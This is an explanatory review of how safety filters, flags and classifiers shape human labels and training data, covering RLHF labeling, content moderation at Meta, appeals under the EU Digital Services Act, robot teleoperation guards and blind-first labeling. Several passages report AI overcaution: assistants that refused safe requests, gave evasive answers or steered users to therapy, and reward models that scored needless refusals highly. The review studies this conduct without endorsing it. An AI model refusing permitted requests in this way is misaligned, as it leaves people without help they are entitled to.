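Some labels may not reflect a belief. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers too readily treat every recorded preference as a real one. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and call these answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

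Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two public datasets. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person rated exactly the same exchange with a chatbot more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled opinion. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The 44 cases show what kinds of instability occur, but not how common they are, because they were selected for inconsistency. The researchers also inferred the causes from the content without interviewing the raters.

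In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. These figures come from only three pairs of prompts, so other wording could produce quite different results.

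Raters with above-average consistency scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the others. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A project that excludes inconsistent raters to improve quality could therefore make its safety labels stricter unintentionally.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a trained model. A consistent rater also isn't necessarily thoughtful. Someone who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, whether she believes all the prompts are dangerous or has decided that a high score will never get her into trouble.

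### How chatbots became over-cautious

Developers have often found that chatbots refuse harmless requests, and the cause can be how the data was collected rather than cautious labelers. Early versions of the assistant that Bai and colleagues trained frequently recommended therapy or professional help when users expressed any displeasure. The researchers mainly blamed their data collection. Red-teamers chose the more harmful of two answers at each step, so the model learned what to avoid and could score well by replying "I can't answer that", but it saw few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request.

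*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest account of an instruction that produced cautious labels. It reports that crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, probably because the instructions asked only for the more harmless answer. Evasive answers are completely harmless, so workers who chose them were following the instructions and need not have liked the answers or feared a penalty.

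For later tests, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent answer when both were equally harmless. A model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness then had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over one trained only for helpfulness. They attribute this to the new instructions, which penalised evasive answers. But they had also hired workers through a different company, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

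At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues found that a model could become over-cautious even if no individual label was wrong. Their first model trained with human safety data refused every safe request in the test. The annotators had collected varied answers, as instructed, but the instructions didn't specify how often to include a refusal of a safe request. Only a third of the safe requests had a refusal among their answers, so the annotators rated refusals high three times as often as low.

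If a labeler rates four answers to the coffee question and none of them is a refusal, her ratings contain no evidence that refusing would be worse, even if she rates all four perfectly. But the reward model learns from other prompts that refusals deserve high scores. OpenAI's reward model scored unnecessary refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers fixed this by replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe request with a refusal.

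The corrected model was still cautious. The table compares it with a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained with the researchers' method, in which a language model checks answers against explicit rules.

| Training | Safe requests not refused | Answers without prohibited content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Human safety ratings added | 84.7% | 100% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.0% | 97.3% |

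The remaining refusals could come from cautious ratings, the mix of examples or the way the reward model generalised. Human annotators labelled 3,192 of the 5,871 training prompts as needing some kind of refusal, and an automatic classifier labelled 3,016 of the same 5,871 that way. This small gap isn't good evidence that the annotators were too cautious, because the researchers had balanced the set according to the human labels and had no independent standard for which labels were right.

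Mu and colleagues give one example of annotators relying on their own assumptions. When judging answers to people who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. The annotators probably thought this was the responsible choice. Clearer instructions could correct the mistake without any change to flags or penalties.

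Raters who set their own criteria don't seem to favour refusals. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd workers to rate answers for overall quality and another to mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other error, including factual errors. Answers with a cautious, uncertain tone also received the lowest ratings, perhaps partly because more of them were refusals. But the tasks were summarising news, describing products and explaining how to do things, so the raters had little reason to worry about safety.

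### Three reasons for the same cautious label

No published experiment appears to have tested whether safety flags make chatbot labelers too cautious by showing the flags to some labelers and not others. There is fairly good evidence that instructions can lead labelers to give cautious labels, although it comes from projects that changed several things at once. The driving study is modest evidence that beliefs matter too. Fear of being flagged may plausibly affect labels as well, because labelers have an incentive to match a reviewer, but nobody has measured how often it changes a safety label.

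A project would have to change one condition at a time to tell the three causes apart. Suppose a labeler currently chooses the coffee answer with the burn warning. If only one cause explains her choice and she has not formed a habit, it should change as follows.

| Reason for choosing the warning | Flag removed | Instruction removed | Asked in confidence for her own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction asks for it | Warning | Plain answer | Plain answer |
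| She believes it is better | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| She fears a flag | Plain answer | Warning | Plain answer |

The reasons can overlap, and the table would class a labeler who has adopted the flag's verdict as a believer.

A cautious label that merely follows the instruction is fine if the labeler's role is to apply the designers' judgement, but of little use if the designers wanted independent evidence. Coyne regards Anthropic's 2022 project as an attempt to gather independent evidence, since the researchers mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

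### What the public data can reveal

The helpfulness data from that project are public and probably contain relatively few labels given out of fear. The researchers chose workers mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement, though they banned a few for very poor work. The researchers' own labels later matched the crowd workers' only about 63% of the time. The disagreement could reflect independent opinions, careless work or both. Early in the project, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, so the labels may mostly reflect the views of a small group.

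Other public datasets come from more closely supervised work. The 70 full-time crowd workers who labeled *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of safety judgements, worked with the researchers and a quality-control team from their employer. Over two months, the agreement rate rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The workers may have learned the safety categories or how to predict their checkers' judgements, and relabeling some early items without review could help show which.

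*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a related dataset, is even harder to interpret. Annotators saw labels and explanations suggested by GPT-4 before choosing their own, and an eight-person team then reviewed the results. A cautious label could therefore come from the written categories, the annotator's own belief, GPT-4's suggestion or the expectation of review.

In PRISM and PluriHarms, the same people rated repeated or similar items, so researchers can estimate how much a person's ratings vary without a flag. This estimate is useful for judging a flag's effect, because a labeler who changes a rating after seeing a flag might have changed it anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare ratings given with and without flags in their analysis. They point out that more widely used datasets mostly lack repeated items.

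To separate the three causes, a dataset would have to include the exact instructions in force, an anonymous code for each labeler, every flag the labeler saw and their labels for the same items under different conditions. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent public collections released for models are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. Labeling companies may well hold suitable records, since they need to track reviews and rejected work, but Lambert notes that their standard contracts often prohibit buyers from publishing the data.

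## When does this adaptation correct a misplaced boundary, and when does it hide one?

People who adapt to a safety filter can make up for its mistakes. An operator who knows that the filter allows overfull cups can stop pouring earlier, and her recordings will then contain fewer spills than if she had relied on the filter alone. If the filter is already too strict, the same habit removes even more good examples. In both cases the filter rarely intervenes, so a team that judges it by its interventions will probably conclude that it works well.

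### Four cases with one coffee mug

Suppose again that a mug is safe up to 95% full. A filter that stops the pour at 90% is too tight, and one that stops it at 98% is too loose. The operator can stop before the limit, or she can rely on the filter and pour until it stops her.

| Filter | Operator | Filter's log | Next dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too tight (90%) | Stops at 80% | Almost no interventions | No cups above 80% |
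| Too tight (90%) | Pours until the filter stops her | An intervention in most pours | Many cups at 90%, none above |
| Too loose (98%) | Stops at 90% | Almost no interventions | Safe cups, none above 90% |
| Too loose (98%) | Pours until the filter stops her | An intervention in most pours | Many cups at 98%, with spills |

The number of interventions depends on how the operator behaves and hardly at all on whether the boundary is in the right place. Only the operator who stops at 90% under the loose filter improves the data, because she keeps the spills out of it. But the filter stays loose, and the project team has no reason to fix it.

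Operators who rely on the filter give worse commands but leave more evidence that its limit is misplaced. Someone may ask whether pours were dangerous if the tight filter interrupts most of them, and if the loose filter lets cups spill, the spills are on video. An operator who stops at 80% gives nobody a reason to check the limit. If developers retrain the filter on her recordings, the limit may tighten further, as in the earlier example of the cup and the laptop.

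The same cases occur in labeling. A labeler corrects a loose boundary when she rejects a harmful answer that the safety tool didn't flag. If she instead approves every unflagged answer, the harmful one enters the dataset marked as approved by a person.

### A classifier that looks better when people withhold more

Projects often judge a classifier by its precision, the share of its blocks that are correct. Suppose people submit 10,000 items to a platform, of which 400 are unacceptable and 500 are acceptable but close to the boundary. The classifier blocks 360 of the unacceptable items and 300 of the borderline ones, and lets everything else through. Its precision is 360/660, or 54.5%.

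People then learn that borderline items often disappear, and they withhold 400 of the 500. The classifier has not changed, so it still blocks 60% of the borderline items it receives, now 60 out of 100. The last column of the table shows the case where the classifier also deters people from submitting half of the unacceptable items.

| | Before people adapt | They withhold 400 borderline items | They also withhold 200 unacceptable items |
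|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable items blocked | 360 | 360 | 180 |
| Acceptable items blocked | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Precision | 54.5% | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| Acceptable items withheld | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Acceptable items lost in total | 300 | 460 | 460 |
| Unacceptable items let through | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Precision rises by 31 points in the second column, but the platform loses 160 more acceptable items than before. The classifier would have blocked 240 of the 400 withheld items anyway, so the other 160 are the new loss. The log shows an improvement because it records 240 fewer wrongful blocks but doesn't record the withheld items. Justified appeals would also fall, from 30 to 6, if one in ten people with a wrongly blocked item appealed.

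The third column is better than the second, since fewer unacceptable items get through and no more acceptable ones are lost. Its precision is lower because deterring real violations removes some of the classifier's correct blocks. A project therefore can't tell from a change in precision whether people are giving up harmful posts or harmless ones.

If people knew exactly where the boundary was, they would withhold only the 300 acceptable items that the classifier would have blocked. The classifier's precision would then be 100%, but the platform would still lose those 300 items.

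The effect can also carry over into the next classifier, even if reviewers label every submission correctly. Suppose the unacceptable items look much like the borderline ones. Before people adapted, 500 of these 900 similar items (56%) were acceptable. Afterwards, only 100 of 500 (20%) were. A classifier trained on the later labels would learn that such items are usually unacceptable and may therefore block more of them.

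The figure of 400 is an assumption, and some filters may cause no withdrawal. Writers on some platforms post less after moderation, but *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In those trials, filtering changed what was visible but not what users did.

### Careful users and a loose guard

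Users' restraint can also make an overly permissive safety tool look sufficient. Suppose a classifier catches half of all unacceptable items and wrongly blocks 10 acceptable ones out of every 10,000 submissions. A company tests it with experienced users, who rarely submit anything unacceptable, and then opens the service to everyone.

| Per 10,000 items | Experienced users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
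| Unacceptable items submitted | 20 | 400 |
| Unacceptable items blocked | 10 | 200 |
| Unacceptable items let through | 10 | 200 |
| Acceptable items blocked | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 50% | 95.2% |

During the trial, one item in a thousand is harmful and gets past the classifier. The company might credit the classifier for this low rate, but the users are mostly responsible for it. After the launch, 20 times as many harmful items get through. Precision also nearly doubles, because the classifier has more real violations to catch.

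The classifier's recall, the share of unacceptable items it blocks, is 50% throughout. To measure recall, the company would have to check some of the items the classifier allowed. In a trial with careful users, it would have to check many, since only about 10 in 10,000 would be unacceptable. A robot project would face a similar problem if it tested a loose filter with expert operators who never bring a cup near the laptop, and then hired beginners.

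Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, analyse how a classifier changes the group of people it judges. In their model, a firm screens job applicants with a classifier. Those who pass take a costly test, and the firm hires them if they turn out to be qualified. For each group of candidates, the firm publishes the share of those passing the screening who were qualified. A candidate applies if

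published share for her group ≥ cost of the test / value of the job

If the test costs half as much as the job is worth, a group with a share of 70% applies and a group with a share of 40% stays away. The firm then sees how its classifier performs only on the first group. Horowitz and colleagues construct examples in which accuracy among the people who apply is higher than, lower than, or the same as the firm had assumed. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the firm's choice of classifier can determine which groups apply, so a firm could raise its accuracy by discouraging the groups it finds hardest to judge. The experiments combined real data with simulated applicants, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how strongly people respond.

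### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

People trying to find out whether a boundary is too tight can't observe what would have happened if the guard had not intervened. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term from Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The paper's example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will come back for the hearing only if the judge releases him. The outcome is missing for everyone the judge keeps in jail, and the judge did not choose those people at random.

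D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem from his own work for a company that made small loans. The company wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. If an officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record who was right. It could not do this for loans that an officer refused and the AI would have approved, because those loans were never made.

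Suppose the AI would have approved 80 of the applicants whom officers refused, out of 1,000 in total. If all 80 would have repaid, the officers made 80 mistakes that the AI would have avoided. If all 80 would have defaulted, the AI would have made 80 mistakes that the officers avoided. Counting both kinds of mistake equally, the difference between the two error rates could lie anywhere in a range of

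2 × 80/1,000 = 16 percentage points

More applications of the same kind would not narrow this range, because the outcomes would be missing for the new refusals too.

A robotics project can test a stricter filter on old recordings by checking whether the additional pours it would stop ended in a spill. As with the cup and the laptop, though, the recordings can't support a looser filter. A team that changes its guards only when its records justify it will therefore find them easier to tighten than to loosen.

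The problem is milder with text because a platform that keeps a blocked post can have someone reread it and decide whether it broke the rules, although nobody will know how readers would have reacted. A withheld post is harder to study than a blocked post or a refused loan because the platform has no record of it, whereas a lender can count the applications it refused. In the example with 10,000 items, the platform could re-examine all 60 wrongful blocks without learning that people had withheld another 400 acceptable items.

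People also act on things that nobody recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that this compounds the problem, because cases that look alike in the data may have looked different to the person deciding. For example, an operator may stop a pour because they see the mug wobble when the camera doesn't capture it. A developer would then be wrong to assume that this mug would have behaved like similar ones in the dataset.

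*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) deals with child-welfare hotlines, where a call has an investigation outcome only if a call worker passes it on. It proposes learning from decisions that experts agree on. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they share knowledge, but operators who all fear the same filter will also agree.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) uses a different approach, randomly assigning which cases come with an AI recommendation. D'Amour notes that this approach assumes the decision on one case does not affect the outcome of another. Adaptation can break this assumption, since a writer who loses one post may withhold the next.

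### Predictions that came true because people changed

In the precision example, the classifier's record improved because difficult items disappeared. A record can also improve when the same people stay but their behaviour shifts towards the machine's output. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports this in a game with two boxes. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted she would take both. The prediction was final before she chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

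In one experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. For 100 of them it always predicted "only Box B", and for the other 101 it always predicted "both boxes". The supposed AI did not analyse anyone, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

The increase in the AI's accuracy came from the group for whom it always predicted "both boxes". In that group, fewer people took Box B alone as the game went on, and by the last round only 30.6% did. Choices in the other group stayed about the same. Participants did not think the AI was improving, and their estimates of its accuracy stayed at about 57.6%. Someone who saw only the AI's actual accuracy figures could easily have concluded that it was improving.

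Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Simple learning from rewards may explain much of it.

| The AI always predicts | Pay for taking only Box B | Pay for taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $4 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1 |

People who took Box B alone when the AI predicted "both boxes" got nothing, so they had a reason to try something else. In the other group, the same choice earned $3 every time, and people may have been satisfied enough to repeat it. Nobody played five rounds against a random device, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the change depended on people believing that an AI was predicting them.

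Their experiments with a single choice are better evidence on that point. In the first, 41% of people took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel filled the box. Another experiment used hypothetical situations, such as whether to accept a second job interview when the first company had already decided based on a prediction of the candidate's choice. People gave up the extra option in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's. Many people therefore gave up an option to fit a prediction they could no longer influence.

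A guard's measured accuracy could rise because labelers learn to agree with it. If a labeler loses points whenever she contradicts a flag, she may contradict flags less often each week. The flags would then match the final labels more closely, even if nobody had changed the software.

### What happened when Meta removed less

A platform can learn about its boundary by moving it. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. It began to rely more on users' reports before acting on less serious violations. It also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the confidence threshold for others to remove a post.

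According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. This estimate, which excludes large spam attacks, implies a precision of 80–90%. By the end of March, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

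A platform can make fewer mistakes without getting better at judging posts. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts and 150 of those removals, or 15%, are wrong. If it then removes only 240 posts and is still wrong 15% of the time, it makes 36 mistakes, which is 76% fewer. The digital rights organisation SMEX criticised Meta for this, arguing that its numbers improved partly because it was looking for fewer violations.

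Precision is a fairer measure, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram worldwide. That may be only slightly better than in December 2024, though the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of removal. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but almost any safety tool would do well on that measure because it divides mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts.

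Meta tracks the prevalence of harmful content, roughly the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. After Meta loosened enforcement, prevalence hardly changed for most types of violation in the first quarter of 2025, which suggests that many of the abandoned removals had done little to protect users. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception. Its prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and Meta attributed part of the increase to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Prevalence rose again in the second quarter because of those efforts, which shows that part of the old boundary had been useful, and Meta took additional measures to limit the increase.

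Later figures are harder to interpret because Meta had changed both its rules and the training of the reviewers who label the samples used to measure prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a fall in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025, which is still about twice the level before the rules changed. Meta had retrained the reviewers in the third quarter, and it attributed that quarter's increase largely to the retraining.

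All of these measures compare posts with Meta's own policies, so a removal that follows an overly strict policy still counts as correct. The measures also cover only posts that exist, so they can't show how much people held back before January 2025 or whether they stopped holding back afterwards.

*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests at Meta by June 2026. Meta told the newspaper that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers. It also plans to use AI tools to measure prevalence. If those tools miss the same harmful posts as the models that remove content, the published figures will leave those posts out.

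Wallace describes a mistake that came to light. In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action, and later blamed its automated systems. The organisers noticed at once and complained in public. If a supporter had decided not to post because she expected the same treatment, there would have been no post or account for Meta to restore.

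### A boundary that was too tight on purpose

Anthropic knew that its boundary was too strict because it had deliberately set it that way. When it released its model Claude Fable 5, safety classifiers sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate people with legitimate questions, but it considered the possible harm from misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, serious enough to justify the restriction. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts about harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology questions sent to the other model fell by about 85%.

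Under the new boundary, the classifier still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". Anthropic chose this margin and can shrink it as its classifiers improve. An operator's private margin is harder to undo because the people running the project don't know it exists. If Anthropic tested the update on questions that users were still asking, the 85% figure would leave out past losses among biologists who had given up and gone elsewhere.

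### Successful appeals

Appeals also provide evidence about wrongful removals. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decisions about their posts or accounts. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions directly to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them.

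Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analysed the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million decisions. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN. The rate also depends on whether duplicate appeals are counted. In Automattic's *Report Appeals*, which covers the blogging site Tumblr, 19% of appeals were duplicates, and the success rate is 43% with them and 52% without them.

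These percentages aren't error rates, because people choose which decisions to appeal. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that appeals are a poor estimate of the number of mistakes but a good lower bound. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 people appeal and 40 of them win. The 40% success rate is weak evidence about the other 900 posts. But if the 40 reversals were right, at least 4% of the removals were wrong, no matter who chose to appeal, and the true share could be higher.

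The bound depends on the second reviewer, who usually has the same policy, training and tools as the first. When a platform reverses a removal, it admits that it misapplied its own rules, but it may also uphold a removal that an outsider would call a mistake. Independent bodies overturned 52% of the closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission. Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 independent decisions in the second half, across a wider set of services. But users brought only about one such dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints, and Maynard notes that it can't be determined from the data whether these cases were unusually strong or the platforms judge themselves too leniently.

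People may also adapt to the appeals process. In the same six months, platforms issued about 1.65 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints, 1.5 million of them by YouTube. A user who has heard of these suspensions might not risk a justified appeal. This could explain YouTube's low reversal rate, but a simpler possible explanation is that YouTube receives many groundless complaints and therefore rejects and penalises more of them.

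### When a person's response can correct the boundary

A person's behaviour can correct a safety tool only if she knows something the tool doesn't account for, her response depends on that knowledge, and the project records her reason.

Suppose a filter treats 100 mugs alike, although 60 are stable enough to fill to 93% and the other 40 would tip over at that level. One operator checks each mug before she pours. Another stops early on nearly all of them to avoid trouble.

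| Operator | Stable mugs filled to 93% | Unstable mugs filled to 93% | Share of filled mugs that are stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each mug | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 93% |
| Stops early with nearly all | 6 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 60% |

When the first operator fills a mug, a developer can be fairly confident that it is stable. The second operator's choices contain no information about stability, because 60% of the mugs she fills are stable, the same share as among all the mugs. She may know as much about mugs as the first operator, but she isn't using that knowledge. The same is true of a labeler who knows that an answer is harmless but labels it according to what her reviewer likes.

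People who break a rule don't necessarily object to it either. Meta lets some users erase a first, less serious violation by completing a short course. Nearly half of those who responded to a question about their violation said they "didn't know the rule". Some may have been making excuses, but those who really didn't know the rule can't have been objecting to it.

Hospitals have long recorded doctors' reasons for overriding software warnings about drugs and treatments, which the software often allows. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 out of 1,243 times (about 60%) and chose a reason from a list. The most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which casts doubt on the reading more than on the alert's rule. Some wrote that the patient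 could not tolerate the recommended drug. A project needs reasons like this because they identify the patients for whom the alert is wrong and the information it lacks.

An override alone is weaker evidence. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of warnings about drug interactions, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate because they put patients at risk or could make treatment less effective. A team that loosened its alerts wherever doctors overrode them would have built those mistakes into the software.

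Asking for a reason doesn't guarantee a useful one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, found that 37.7% of overridden alerts had no recorded reason. For another 43.3%, staff had selected "physician approved override", which identifies who decided but not why. Of the 13,461 reasons staff typed, 68% were meaningless strings such as a single repeated letter. Requiring explanations could also discourage people from objecting, as typed corrections did in the emissions experiment.

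The most useful reasons lead to a specific repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* traces one hospital alert's malfunction to its timing. The alert reminded doctors to check the medicines a patient took at home, but it also appeared when a doctor opened the form before the pharmacist had finished her part. Doctors who dismissed it knew something about the hospital's routine that the alert's designers had overlooked. Changing when the alert appears could help, but making it more or less sensitive would not have.

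Hospital software asks for a reason only after an alert has appeared. A robotics project that copied this would collect reasons from the operator who pours until the filter stops her, but not from the one who always stops at 80% and so never triggers it.

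## How can a project detect and recover what its tools have removed?

To detect that an operator is holding back, a project needs records kept whether or not the filter intervenes, and observations of how she behaves under a different filter. Even a complete log won't include pours that nobody attempted, so recovering those examples is a separate task.

### Records to keep

The basic record for a robot contains the commanded and executed actions at every step, the filter's setting, and a mark wherever the filter took control. The mark matters most for guards like *TAIL-Safe* (2026), which locks the operator's device when she pushes the robot out of the safe set and then steers the robot back. Without the mark, a training program would treat the software's motion during the lock as the operator's.

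A project can compare recordings made with a guard to recordings made without one. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), experts and novices controlled a two-armed robot with no automatic help, and the researchers kept failures and near-failures as well as successes. They collected the data to train an assistance program, but a similar dataset could show how people worked before a guard was added.

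A tool can also label a dangerous step instead of deleting it. In the *MANIGUARD* (2026) simulator, a monitor attaches safety labels to each step of a person's demonstration. If a team later decides that a rule was too strict, the team can change the labels and use the steps.

For text, the equivalent records are abandoned drafts, skipped items and the reasons for both. In the Twitter experiment, someone would have to read the drafts to find out how many of the cancelled replies were acceptable. But people who delete a draft usually assume nobody will read it, so a project could ask for consent and erase drafts after a short time, or store only which rule caused the warning and whether the person then abandoned the draft.

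A fall in skips after a project adds machine verdicts is poor evidence that the items have become clearer, because the verdicts themselves may make people less willing to skip. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people difficult questions about visual details in films and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. People declined 1% of the questions when the advice appeared automatically and 35% when there was no advice. With money at stake for right and wrong answers, the figures were 7% and 39%. Projects should let labelers skip before they see a verdict.

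### Changing the guard at random

Suppose three operators work with a filter that stops the pour when a cup is 90% full. The first stays 10 percentage points below whatever the limit is, the second likes cups 80% full, and the third pours until the filter stops her.

| Filter's limit | Keeps a margin | Prefers 80% | Relies on the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
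| 95% | 85% | 80% | 95% |

The first two operators look identical until the project changes the limit. If the project chooses the limit at random for each session, the choice of operators and their practice can make the cups fuller under one limit than another only by chance.

The result depends on what the operators know. The first operator never reaches the limit, so she will keep pouring to 80% unless somebody tells her the limit has changed. The third doesn't need to be told, but she may flood the table if the project secretly switches her filter off, so that test belongs in a simulator or over a sink with cold water.

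It is also better to change the guard between sessions than between single pours, because habits can carry over, as they did in Treiman and colleagues' experiments. A few practice pours at the start of each session would help.

The experiment need not be large to detect a big effect. Suppose 20% of pours go above 85% without the filter and 10% do with it. With n pours in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

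√(0.2 × 0.8/n + 0.1 × 0.9/n) = 0.5/√n

With 100 pours each, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 10-point difference would be two standard errors, which is just about enough. In practice the project would need more pours, preferably from more operators, because one person's pours resemble each other.

*OopsieVerse* (2026) uses part of this design. It includes simulated demonstrations, recorded with and without live feedback on damage, for tasks such as shelving groceries and picking up an egg. Robots trained on all the demonstrations put a cereal box near or against fragile objects more often than robots trained on the safer data. The feedback was meant to make operators more careful, and the results suggest that it did. A test for excessive care would also count how often operators avoided places where the box would have done no harm.

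Randomly chosen sessions without a guard would be especially useful where the same guard limits both the demonstrations and the finished robot. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (2026) infers guardrails from failed attempts and uses them both while people record demonstrations and when the robot works alone. If such a guardrail is too tight, the demonstrations and the finished robot will both stay inside it, so neither will provide evidence that it is too tight.

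For labels, *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* proposes an experiment in which some reviewers can see an earlier reviewer's answer and others can't. If a company can't interfere with its reviews, the paper suggests a difference-in-differences comparison like the one in the study of Zhihu. The paper reports no results from either design.

### A blind label, a verdict and a revision

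A labeling project can measure a verdict's influence on each item by asking for the label twice:

1. The labeler judges the coffee answer on her own, or skips it, and the project stores this blind label.
2. The screen shows the machine's verdict, and the project stores that too.
3. The labeler may revise her label, and the project stores the final version without overwriting the first.

Forensic science has a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that a handwriting expert should study the questioned document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. *Biased and Biasing* links the FBI laboratory's greater use of this order to its having wrongly identified a man named Mayfield. An official review afterwards criticised circular reasoning.

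*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is the best test of the procedure with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's verdicts from the start, while the other eight recorded their own diagnosis first and could then revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its verdicts from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but speeds varied too much to rule out a modest delay from the extra step.

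The blind label improved accuracy when the AI was wrong and reduced it slightly when the AI was right. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, accuracy was 66% with a blind label and 62% without one when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, accuracy on these findings was 94% with a blind label and 96% without one. The AI was right most of the time, so the blind-first group gained nothing overall, getting 90% of all findings correct compared with 91% for the other group.

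The radiologists hardly used the third step, revising 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's 89% of the time, and the AI was correct on 94% of findings. When two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, one of them is correct, so these figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. People may find it hard to give up an answer they have recorded. A project could send such disagreements to another person without telling her which answer came from the AI.

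With both labels and a correct answer, a project can also estimate how strongly people follow good and bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, fitted these equations to participants' numerical estimates:

AI closer to the truth: final = 0.76 + 0.26 × own + 0.74 × AI

Person closer to the truth: final = 2.23 + 0.64 × own + 0.30 × AI

If someone's own estimate is 40 and the AI's is 60, the predicted final answer is about 56 in the first case and 46 in the second. People gave good advice more weight, but they still shifted towards bad advice. Some of the difference might have appeared without advice, because the first equation covers cases where the person's own estimate was worse, and a second look alone might have improved it. Testing a group that gets a second look but no AI estimate would settle this.

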